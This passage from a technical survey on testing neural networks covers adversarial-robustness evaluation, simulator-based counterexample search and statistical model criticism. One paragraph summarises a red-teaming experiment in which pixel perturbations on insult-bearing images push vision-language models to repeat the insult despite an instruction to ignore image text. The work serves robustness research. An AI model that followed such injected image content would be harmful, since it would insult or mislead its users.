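| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Under APGD-CE alone, Pang and colleagues' network appeared to be the most robust of the four, but changing the loss reduced its robust accuracy to zero. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause for the Atzmon network, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made an ordinary PGD attack far more effective. Against Xiao and colleagues' defence, random search did better than any of the gradient methods, which is a common sign of gradient masking because a gradient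 should help an attack. FAB did not succeed on a single image. The four attacks together did better than the best one alone because they succeeded on different images.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 networks without random components. For the exception, its result was within 0.03 percentage points of the published figure. The published figures were more than 10 points too high for 13 networks, and more than 30 points too high for 8 of those.

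Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and stronger attacks exist. Talluri cites a method by Guo and colleagues that gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. A defence built around an unusual component still needs to be tested with an attack designed for that component.

### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leaderboard's figures as collected in July 2026. The table compares the highest of these with the highest that Croce and Hein measured in 2020, which are now out of date.

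| Benchmark and limit per pixel | Best in the 2020 test | Best on RobustBench | Same network, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.53% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.42% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 27.6% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The ImageNet comparison exaggerates the progress, because Croce and Hein tested only one ImageNet network under this limit, on 1,000 images. The best CIFAR-10 network still gets about a quarter of the test images wrong when each pixel can move by 3% of its range. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher accuracy may have been claimed elsewhere.

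Small differences between published figures mean little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that used a quarter of the test images and left out the FAB attack because it was too weak to matter for the networks covered. The results were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper also ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, whereas Bunzel ranks a different method, MeanSparse, first.

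Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. The best conventional networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Part of their lead over robust networks comes from differences in design. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could pair every robust network with a conventional one of the same or the closest standard design, the robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

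According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 at this limit levels off near 90% as network size and training data increase, so 100% is not a realistic expectation. One reason for this plateau is that some of the altered images also fool people, which means the network's answer for such an image may not be an error.

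### More training data and more inference compute

Larger datasets help only modestly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often a change made a model mislabel an image it had previously labelled correctly. On average, ten times more data lowered this rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.4. By the first estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger, would lower the rate by 13.5 points, about as much as one tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so the two effects are hard to separate.

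Data quality may matter more than quantity. DINOv2-G was the most robust model, with a failure rate of 10.3%, and two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times more data came close but did not beat it. These results don't carry over directly to gradient attacks, because Zimmerli and colleagues used random colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects and other alterations that are often plainly visible. They tested one type of mask on six people, who still recognised more than 93% of the images at every strength.

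Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, for example by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning made many text attacks on a language model fail. Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. Attacks optimised against a different model succeeded 46% of the time on o1-v, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of inference compute shown.

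McDonald and colleagues propose that extra compute helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked image. They tested this on three related models that take both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each image had an insult printed on it, and PGD altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the insult. They ran the attack with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The attacker's loss is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the insult. After 300 steps, the loss on the most robust model was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. On the middle model, the instruction made almost no difference (7.0 without it and 7.2 with it). On the model without adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the gap for the most robust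 model is large.

Longer reasoning showed the same pattern. McDonald and colleagues found that it gave a 20-billion-parameter model little protection until they adversarially trained the part that processes images, and then it helped significantly. This suggests that inference compute adds to the robustness a model gained in training but does not replace it.

### Are the perturbations errors or real features?

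Researchers disagree about why such small changes work. After Szegedy and colleagues published their discovery, some suggested that deep networks are so nonlinear that they have blind spots scattered among the ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. A linear classifier is vulnerable for the reason given at the start, and the one-step attack, which assumes linearity, also works on deep networks.

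*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests this assumption. Because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, a program can compute exactly where a straight line between two images passes from one piece to the next. The line from an image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many pieces, and usually more than a line in a random direction did, so the whole path does not lie in one linear piece. But a curve with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, so counting the pieces doesn't show how wrong the linear approximation is. Mądry and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They found that for small ε, the one-step attack often finds examples close to those of PGD. As ε grows, the successful perturbations become less and less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some even point partly against it. The linear account therefore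 seems roughly right close to the image and worse further away.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues shifted the question from the network to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from the input. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

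It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change δ in the perturbation set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0$$

A feature can predict the label well on ordinary inputs but fail when an attacker perturbs them. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 measurements, each equal to 0.05y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where y is the label, +1 or −1. A single measurement has the same sign as y only 52% of the time. The sum of the measurements has a mean of 500y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is almost always right. No other rule would be more accurate on ordinary inputs. But an attacker who moves every measurement by 0.1 against the label changes the mean to −500y, and the sign is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue that accuracy and robustness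 can conflict.

To find out whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label at random for each image in a training set. They altered the image slightly until a trained network gave it that label, then relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with meaningless labels. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

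The new network did far better than guessing. The visible animals in its training images didn't reliably match the labels, so it must have learned something about real cats from the small perturbations. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues gave each image the label of the next class in the list. The visible content now never matched the label, yet the new network still beat chance on real photographs. They concluded that the perturbations contain features that predict the label in ordinary data, although people can't see them and a small change can reverse them.

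The journal *Distill* published several replies later that year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. When he relabelled these and trained a new network on them, it did not learn to classify real images. He argued that such examples are errors of the original network, with no useful feature behind them. Gabriel Goh checked whether some visible, robust information had leaked into the relabelled images. He found some leakage in the version with random labels but none in the version with shifted labels, so the main conclusion still held. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unperturbed images labelled with another network's ordinary mistakes. On this view, the relabelled dataset works partly by passing on what the first network had learned.

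Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never denied that plain errors exist. They claimed that removing such errors would still leave a vulnerability that comes from the data. Nakkiran's result is compatible with that claim, and the two together suggest testing a perturbation on an independently trained network. If it works there too, both networks have probably learned the same pattern from the data.

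Mądry and colleagues' measurements suggest that some adversarial errors are peculiar to one network and others are shared between networks. Seven steps of PGD aimed at their CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy by 37.3 points, from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same attack, computed on an independently trained copy, lowered it by 23.1 points. Most of the damage therefore carried over, and some of the lost strength came from slight differences between the two networks' gradients. Retraining might remove an error peculiar to one network, but shared errors may return, because ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, however fragile.

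### Perturbations that a person can interpret

A pixel perturbation usually looks like noise, so even a successful one gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Networks with strong adversarial training are a partial exception. When McDonald and colleagues perturbed an image of a football to make their most robust model describe it as a cube, the ball visibly changed into something like a cube. On the model without adversarial training, a noise-like pattern was enough and the ball stayed round.

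Another approach restricts the search to changes that mean something to a person. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Their attack optimises the generator's internal numbers instead of the pixels, which produces a patch or region with recognisable shapes and textures. They can optimise it over many photographs at once so that it doesn't depend on the details of any one.

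A person can look at such a patch and guess what the network is responding to. A copy-paste attack tests the guess by pasting an ordinary picture of the suspected object into other photographs. In a well-known example from *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter and colleagues noticed that an image classifier's internal picture of a great white shark included something like the stitching on a baseball, perhaps because of the shark's teeth and gums. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled it a great white shark.

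Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). Their program generates adversarial patches for a chosen wrong label and records their embeddings in the network under test. It then searches a collection of natural images for those with similar embeddings, pastes them into other photographs and keeps the ones that produce the wrong label. The program found hundreds of easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier.

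These attacks can find only flaws that involve something the generator can draw or the image collection contains. A pasted object also changes pixels by far more than the 8/255 limit allows, so somebody has to confirm that the original label still applies. A grey whale with a baseball beside it is still a grey whale, but a large patch may hide the animal.

This gives the developer a general hypothesis, that baseballs make this classifier mistake whales for sharks. It predicts that other baseballs will work on other pictures of whales, and that other round objects of the same size will not. If an orange works equally well, the network is reacting to something more general than stitching, or merely to having part of the picture covered. Researchers can also check whether such methods find flaws that someone has deliberately planted in a network.

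### What success and failure establish

A successful attack produces a counterexample, provided the perturbation has not changed the correct label. The counterexample does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the attack selects a perturbation that causes an error from an enormous number of possible ones.

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. Pang and colleagues' network scored 89.48% under APGD-CE, but its true robust accuracy was zero. A failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the tester has tried attacks that don't share a weakness, including one that doesn't use gradients, and has adapted them to the defence. It also helps to raise ε until any working attack must succeed, as with the grey images, because an attack that still fails is broken.

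Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound on the true figure, however many attacks fail. A proof gives a lower bound, and occasionally both bounds are available. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with verification in mind, and a verifier proved that at least 93.32% of the test digits stay correctly labelled when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. The network still labelled 93.96% of them correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, which leaves at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

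## Counterexamples from simulated and generated scenes

Pixel attacks make small changes to an image, but someone testing a car detector usually also wants to know about larger differences, such as whether it misses cars that are far away or badly lit. A tester can search for these failures by varying the settings of a program that draws the scene. A dozen settings can describe a wide variety of plausible road scenes, whereas a 300 by 300 pixel image has 270,000 colour values, and most combinations of them look like noise.

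Write m for the settings, γ(m) for the picture the program draws, and y(m) for the correct answer it supplies. The tester looks for settings where the network f gives a different answer:

$$f(\gamma(m)) \neq y(m)$$

The renderer written by Dreossi and colleagues has 14 settings, which control the road background, the model and position of up to three cars, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. It includes 35 backgrounds and 36 car pictures. For each background, a person marks the stretch of road where cars may appear and sets how large a car should be at the near and far ends.

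### Three ways to choose the settings

Most renderers provide no gradient, so testers usually draw settings from a distribution and check the results. Uniform random sampling gives every combination of settings the same chance, so the share of failures among the samples estimates how common failures are across the range. But random points leave gaps. If a tester divides the brightness range into 100 equal intervals and draws 100 random values, about 37 intervals will stay empty.

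Low-discrepancy sampling spreads points more evenly than random sampling. A Halton sequence does this by writing the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... in some base and placing each number's digits in reverse order after the point. Base 2, used for one scene setting, gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, ..., so new values fall in the gaps between earlier ones. Another setting uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, ...

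Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of settings from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards those on which the network did worst, and draws again. If the detector does badly in the dark, later batches contain more dark scenes. *VERIFAI* calls samplers that use the network's results active and notes that they find similar counterexamples efficiently, while passive samplers, such as uniform and Halton, are better for finding varied counterexamples.

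### The car-detector experiment

Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet, a network that detects objects for self-driving cars, on 1,500 of their synthetic pictures. On 750 other random pictures, its precision and recall were both about 0.98. For each sampling method, they collected 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training set and kept the rest for testing. They also tried uniform sampling with a minimum distance between any two counterexamples, to make the set more varied.

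The original detector had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.74 on the counterexamples from uniform sampling. On those from cross-entropy sampling, its precision was 0.37 and its recall 0.49. No picture has more than three cars, so missing one brings recall down to 2/3 or less, which is below the threshold of 0.75. Every picture with a missed car therefore counted as a failure.

The table shows how the retrained detectors did on an equal mix of counterexamples from all four methods. For standard augmentation, the researchers cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training pictures.

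| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 pictures | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| With standard augmentation | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| With uniform counterexamples | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| With uniform counterexamples, minimum distance | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| With low-discrepancy counterexamples | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| With cross-entropy counterexamples | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The original detector is a poor baseline here, because the test set consists of pictures it got wrong. Even a detector trained the same way from a different random start would probably get some of them right. Standard augmentation is a fairer baseline, and training on low-discrepancy counterexamples still improves on it by 10 points in precision and 7 in recall.

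Part of that lead may come from having new scenes, since cropping and flipping never produce a new combination of car and road. To separate this effect from the benefit of choosing pictures the original detector failed on, Dreossi and colleagues would have needed another detector trained on 750 new random pictures, but they don't report one.

On average across the test sets, cross-entropy sampling raised precision the most, by 16.1 points, but it raised recall by only 6.2 points, compared with more than 14 for the other counterexample methods. Its counterexamples may have been too similar to one another to help the detector find the cars it was missing elsewhere.

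### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues record each counterexample as a row in an error table. The columns contain either settings, such as brightness, or descriptions, such as the colour of a car or the type of road. A program then looks for patterns across the rows.

For columns without a natural order, the program finds the most common combinations of values. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers concluded that the detector does not detect such white cars, but the count alone doesn't support this because the table omits the scenes the detector got right. Thirteen failures in 15 such scenes would be a serious weakness, whereas 13 in 2,000 would be slightly better than the usual rate under uniform sampling, about one failure per 100 scenes. A tester looking for weak slices therefore needs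 to record the successes too.

For ordered columns, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. The sideways position of the first car had the largest weight in that direction (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). They first suggest that a large weight marks a setting that doesn't matter, because failures occur whatever its value, but then conclude from the large weights that the detector is sensitive to these three settings. The first interpretation makes more sense. If the detector failed only on very dark pictures, all the failures would have nearly the same brightness, and brightness would get a weight near zero.

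The table was still a useful guide for the sampler. Failures most often involved a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette or a light green Fiat, and backgrounds such as a narrow forest bridge or an indoor car park. When the researchers restricted sampling to the settings the table picked out, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Adding only 250 pictures found this way gave a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.88 on the mixed test set, the same as adding 750 pictures found by uniform sampling.

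Halton sampling found 287 counterexamples, which is surprisingly many because it covers the same space as uniform sampling, only more evenly, and so should find failures at roughly the same rate. Dreossi and colleagues report that finding a counterexample took 92 seconds with Halton sampling and 30 with uniform sampling. Both results can be right only if each Halton attempt took more than eight times as long as a uniform one. The error table's advantage over uniform sampling is clear, but I would put less weight on its small lead over Halton.

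### Search time as a sign of safety

To see whether the search would stop finding failures, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the search and retraining several times with uniform sampling. The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. They stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They describe this growing difficulty as "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance".

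This is more reasonable for uniform sampling than for an active sampler, which may have got stuck. A uniform sampler needs about 100 scenes to find a failure if one scene in 100 is a failure, and about 400 if one in 400 is. Assuming each round collected the same number of counterexamples at the same speed, the failure rate in the third round was 6/26, or 23%, of the original rate.

However, the remaining failures were worse: the detector's precision on the newest counterexamples fell from 0.70 to 0.59 and then to 0.53. Multiplying each precision's shortfall from 1 by the estimated failure rate gives 0.30, 0.18 and 0.11 on a relative scale, so the overall loss of precision from failures still fell by nearly two-thirds. Retraining also undid some earlier progress. The best detector from the first round had a precision of 0.82 on that round's counterexamples, but three of the four detectors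 from the third round scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on them.

The search times are therefore decent evidence that failures became rarer among the scenes this renderer produces. But the training and test pictures all used the same 35 backgrounds and 36 cars, which the detector may have fitted closely. The search times are no evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar road.

### Failures that develop over time

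A car may miss a traffic cone in one picture and detect it a moment later without any harm. The *VERIFAI* toolkit can test the whole system in a simulator, including the network, the controller and the vehicle, with a requirement on what the vehicle does. The requirement can produce a score as well as a verdict. For "stay at least 1 metre from every cone", with d(t) as the distance to the nearest cone at time t, a suitable score is

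$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 1$$

A run that scores 0.2 passes narrowly and one that scores −0.3 fails, so an active sampler can move towards lower scores even before it finds a failure.

In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down car and some cones. The search could vary where everything stood, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the two cars collided.

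In another test, the developers varied the conditions for a network trained to balance a pole on a cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. They describe these runs both as random and as guided by the network's training reward. The 3.8% is an estimate of a failure rate only if the runs were random.

When a search can control other drivers, it can make almost any system fail, because an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. They use a model of how probable each disturbance x is in each situation s, where a disturbance might be a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. The search maximises

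$$\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

Suppose a car leaves its lane once sideways pushes add up to 4, and each push follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A push of size x lowers the log-probability by x²/2. A single push of 4 lowers it by 8, while four pushes of 1 lower it by only 2 in total, so a search for the most likely failure should find the series of small pushes.

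Lee and colleagues turn this into a task for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the reward is the log-probability of the disturbance. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, and any other run receives a penalty equal to how far it was from a failure. If the program cannot see the simulator's internal state, it chooses only the seeds of the random number generator, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure.

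Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the ACAS Xu networks described earlier. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. They say it is uncertain whether failures were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search missed them.

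The search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. In some of them, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which suggests that the search can find real design flaws.

A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one of them fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 failures that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, the older system. These counts can't replace failure rates, because the search was looking for failures. In separate simulations of ordinary encounters, ACAS X lowered the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

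Lee and colleagues explored the possible sequences with a tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and trained a neural network to choose the disturbances, which found more likely failures more efficiently. The tester still has to define failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near-misses as examples for cars, but a search that counts every near-miss as a failure may return many events that nobody needs to fix.

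### Combining settings in a 3D renderer

With a three-dimensional renderer, a tester can rotate an object or change its lighting, which is hard to do by pasting flat pictures. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool that lets users choose and combine such changes, called controls. They used it to test ResNet-18, an image classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, with 3D models of 16 kinds of object.

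Some failures appeared only with a combination of controls. The classifier usually recognised an orange at twice the normal size, but failed at that size against one well-lit mountain background. A test that varied only the size or only the background could miss this failure.

They also rendered a coffee mug against 408 backgrounds. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, although mugs are far more common indoors. Clutter may explain this, since accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. In another test, they covered objects in animal skins such as zebra and crocodile, which lowered accuracy by 90 to 95% on images the classifier had got right. Objects with these textures are rare in practice, so this result is more useful for understanding what the classifier relies on than for predicting errors in use.

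### Image generators as a source of scenes

Somebody has to build every object that a renderer draws. An image generator learns from pictures instead, so it can produce a wider range of scenes with less manual work. One common type, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a method that searches for failures using a diffusion model. HyNeA leaves the model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers, which has no effect at first. It generates a picture, passes it to the network under test, and computes gradients back through every denoising step to adjust the copy, repeating this until the picture causes the chosen error. On ImageNet categories, each of three classifiers misclassified all the final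 pictures, and a picture took between 64 and 98 seconds on average. In generated road scenes, HyNeA made the YOLOv8 detector fail every time, while an older method that mutates the generator's internal numbers succeeded 72% of the time.

Generated images can also help predict how accuracy will change in a new setting. For *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on chest X-rays labelled with the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. They used it to encode an X-ray as numbers and decode those numbers with a different scanner label, aiming to keep the patient's anatomy and diagnosis the same. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one scanner and compared the change in performance on altered images with the change on real images from the other scanner.

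Across 18 results, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93. The best simple alteration, sharpening the image, reached only 0.30. Performance fell when the classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, so a method could achieve a high correlation just by predicting these directions correctly. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, was 0.49, slightly below the 0.53 or so expected from getting every direction right and ranking the classifiers at random within each. The scanner test is therefore little evidence that the method can tell which classifier will suffer most from a given change. The evidence is better for changes in recorded sex, where τ was 0.70, too high to come from direction alone. On mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the altered images often understated how much performance would fall.

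### From rendered scenes to real photographs

Dreossi and colleagues used only synthetic pictures so that their training and test data would come from the same source. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about real roads.

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether a classifier's successes and failures on rendered scenes carry over to real photographs. They set up a real room to match a 3D model and, for each object, chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated each scene by hand and photographed it. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. If the simulation were unrelated to reality, the results would agree about 50% of the time, because half the renderings were failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as hammers and drills, whose reflections are hard to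 reproduce.

They had modelled this room carefully, and 3D models made with less care can be misleading. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised only 17.5% of renderings of their bowl, compared with 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. It recognised every rendering of their baseball but only 66% of the photographs of baseballs. Differences in pose and background explain some of the gap, but a tester who relied on the renderings would wrongly conclude that the classifier is weak on bowls and reliable on baseballs.

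### Generated images that lose their label

The correct label of a rendered image is known, but a generator may change an image of a hen so much that it no longer shows a hen. A classifier that then gives a different label is correct. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), human judges assess separately whether an image is valid and whether a valid image keeps its original label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) points out that an image nobody could observe in the real world may not be worth a tester's time, even if it causes an error.

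Weissl and colleagues asked 20 people to judge pictures from their own method, HyNeA, and two earlier ones, GIFTbench and Mimicry. The raters judged that the original label still applied 79% of the time for HyNeA, 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. Every HyNeA picture fooled the classifiers, but about a fifth of these apparent failures may not be failures. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and the GIFTbench figure is based on four pictures.

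The researchers kept a starting picture only if the network being tested recognised the requested object in it. This filter removes some badly drawn pictures, but it also discards good ones that the network already gets wrong.

The text prompt is no more reliable as a source of truth. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more than 247,000 groups of errors in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and linked them to a shortage of relevant training data. A tester looking for unusual scenes is therefore likely to ask for the things the generator draws badly. Weissl and colleagues made their road scenes with a version of the same generator, and their raters judged only the ImageNet pictures.

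### Settings the designer left out

A search can vary only what the simulator includes. Dreossi and colleagues' renderer has no setting for a pedestrian or a dirty lens, so it can't show how either affects the detector. Stammel and colleagues' generator can simulate images from a type of scanner only if it was trained on images from that type, so it can't be used to test for a scanner that no hospital has used yet.

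Leaving things out of a simulator can also make failures look more likely than they are. Lee and colleagues found encounters in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the traffic alert that real pilots would have received beforehand, so these failures should be even rarer than it predicts. The simulator also gave the system perfect sensor readings, which may have hidden other failures.

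Results from the existing controls sometimes suggest a new one to add. When Leclerc and colleagues broke down the mug results by which part was visible, they found that accuracy was lower when the inside was showing. Their mug was empty, while many mugs in ImageNet contain coffee, so they added a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. Changing the liquid changed the classifier's prediction for 79% of the camera positions, and the classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. One of the researchers did all this in less than a day.

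## Model criticism by comparing data with a model

Model criticism compares real data with a description of that data, such as a fitted model or a handful of typical examples, to find where the description is wrong. Unlike a search in a simulator, it needs no list of settings to vary.

### Posterior predictive checks

Box, as described earlier, separated criticising a model from fitting it. To criticise a model, a statistician chooses a number T that summarises a dataset, simulates many datasets Y from the model, and counts how often they look at least as extreme as the real one:

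$$p = P\bigl(T(Y) \ge T(Y_{\text{obs}})\bigr)$$

A small p means that the model would rarely produce data like these.

Suppose a detector errs on 7 of 20 video frames, and a simple model assumes that each frame has the same, independent chance of an error. The model's fitted error rate of 35% matches the data exactly. But the errors come in clumps, so the record switches between right and wrong only 3 times. If errors were independent, all 77,520 ways of placing 7 errors among 20 frames would be equally likely, and only 164 of them have 3 switches or fewer. With T defined as minus the number of switches, so that few switches count as extreme, the p-value is 0.2%, which suggests that the model describes the timing of the errors poorly even though it matches their overall rate.

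Checks differ in the parameters they use to simulate data. Box drew the parameters from the prior, which describes what the statistician believed before seeing any data. A posterior predictive check draws them from the posterior, and a plug-in check uses the single fitted setting, which is usually all that is available for a neural network. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani argue that posterior and plug-in checks are more useful than prior checks for very flexible models. A network design covers so many networks that it is hard to show that none of them could have produced the data. Asking whether the trained network could have produced the data is easier and more informative.

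All these checks depend on the choice of the statistic T. Counting the errors in the video example would not have revealed the clumping, because the fitted model gets that number right. A statistician who doesn't already suspect clumping may never try a statistic that detects it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the witness function

Lloyd and Ghahramani let a calculation choose the statistic. They start with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is

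$$k(x, x') = \exp\bigl(-\gamma \,\|x - x'\|^2\bigr)$$

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so that only very close points count as similar.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in average value that any function in a set F can show:

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in F}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[f(z)]\bigr)$$

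F contains the functions that the kernel can build, up to a fixed size. Without the size limit, anyone could double the difference by doubling f. The function that achieves the maximum is the witness function. Nobody has to search for it, because it has a simple formula. For n data points x₁, ..., xₙ and m simulated points z₁, ..., z_m, the estimate is, up to a scaling factor,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

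The function f(x) is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the simulated points. A positive value means the model produces too few points near x, and a negative value means it produces too many. The average of f over the data minus its average over the simulated points is the squared MMD.

Lloyd and Ghahramani first tried this on Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, which include two outliers. They fitted a normal distribution, drew 1,000 points from it and used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to estimate how large the MMD would be by chance. The p-value was below 0.001. The witness function showed that the fitted curve had too little mass in the centre and too much on either side, which suggests a distribution with heavier tails.

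Then they fitted the curve again without the two outliers, and the p-value for the full data rose to about 0.5. The new curve describes the outliers very badly, but the test did not detect the misfit. They defend this by arguing that a test sensitive to every kind of discrepancy would have little power to detect any of them. This insensitivity is still a serious limitation for someone looking for rare failures. With a narrow kernel, a tight group of points that the model never produces adds only the square of its share of the data to the squared MMD, so a group that makes up 1% of the data adds 0.0001.

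### What the test found in digit models

Lloyd and Ghahramani also tested two kinds of neural network that generate handwritten digits. The simpler kind, a restricted Boltzmann machine, had one hidden layer of 500 units. They generated 3,000 images from it and compared them with real MNIST digits, one digit at a time. Density estimates are unreliable in 784 dimensions, so they first reduced each image to two numbers with principal component analysis.

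The samples looked like digits, but the p-value was below 0.001 for all ten digits. Among the images that the network produced too often, a 2 and a 3 looked much alike. To check whether this network was just unlucky, the researchers trained 1,500 more from different random starts and took one image from each. Every p-value was again below 0.001. Some networks drew a 0 when asked for a 7, or a 5 when asked for an 8. Because each network contributed only one image, the fault must lie in the design or the training method.

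A deep belief network, which has more layers, mostly drew the right digit. But in the images it over-produced, the 2, 3, 7 and 8 faded in and out, a flaw that Lloyd and Ghahramani call ghosting. The under-produced images, which resemble real digits that the network generates too rarely, showed no ghosting. The p-value was 0.150 for the digit 4 and 0.010 for the digit 7, but the result for 7 is weak evidence because Lloyd and Ghahramani ran ten tests.

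Most of the networks discussed so far predict an output from an input rather than generate images. To test such models, Lloyd and Ghahramani keep the real inputs, simulate only the outputs, and compare the real pairs with the simulated ones. By this test, linear regression misdescribed 11 of 13 time series, and the most elaborate of the four methods they tried misdescribed 4. In records of solar activity, the test identified a period when the data varied much less than one model predicted.

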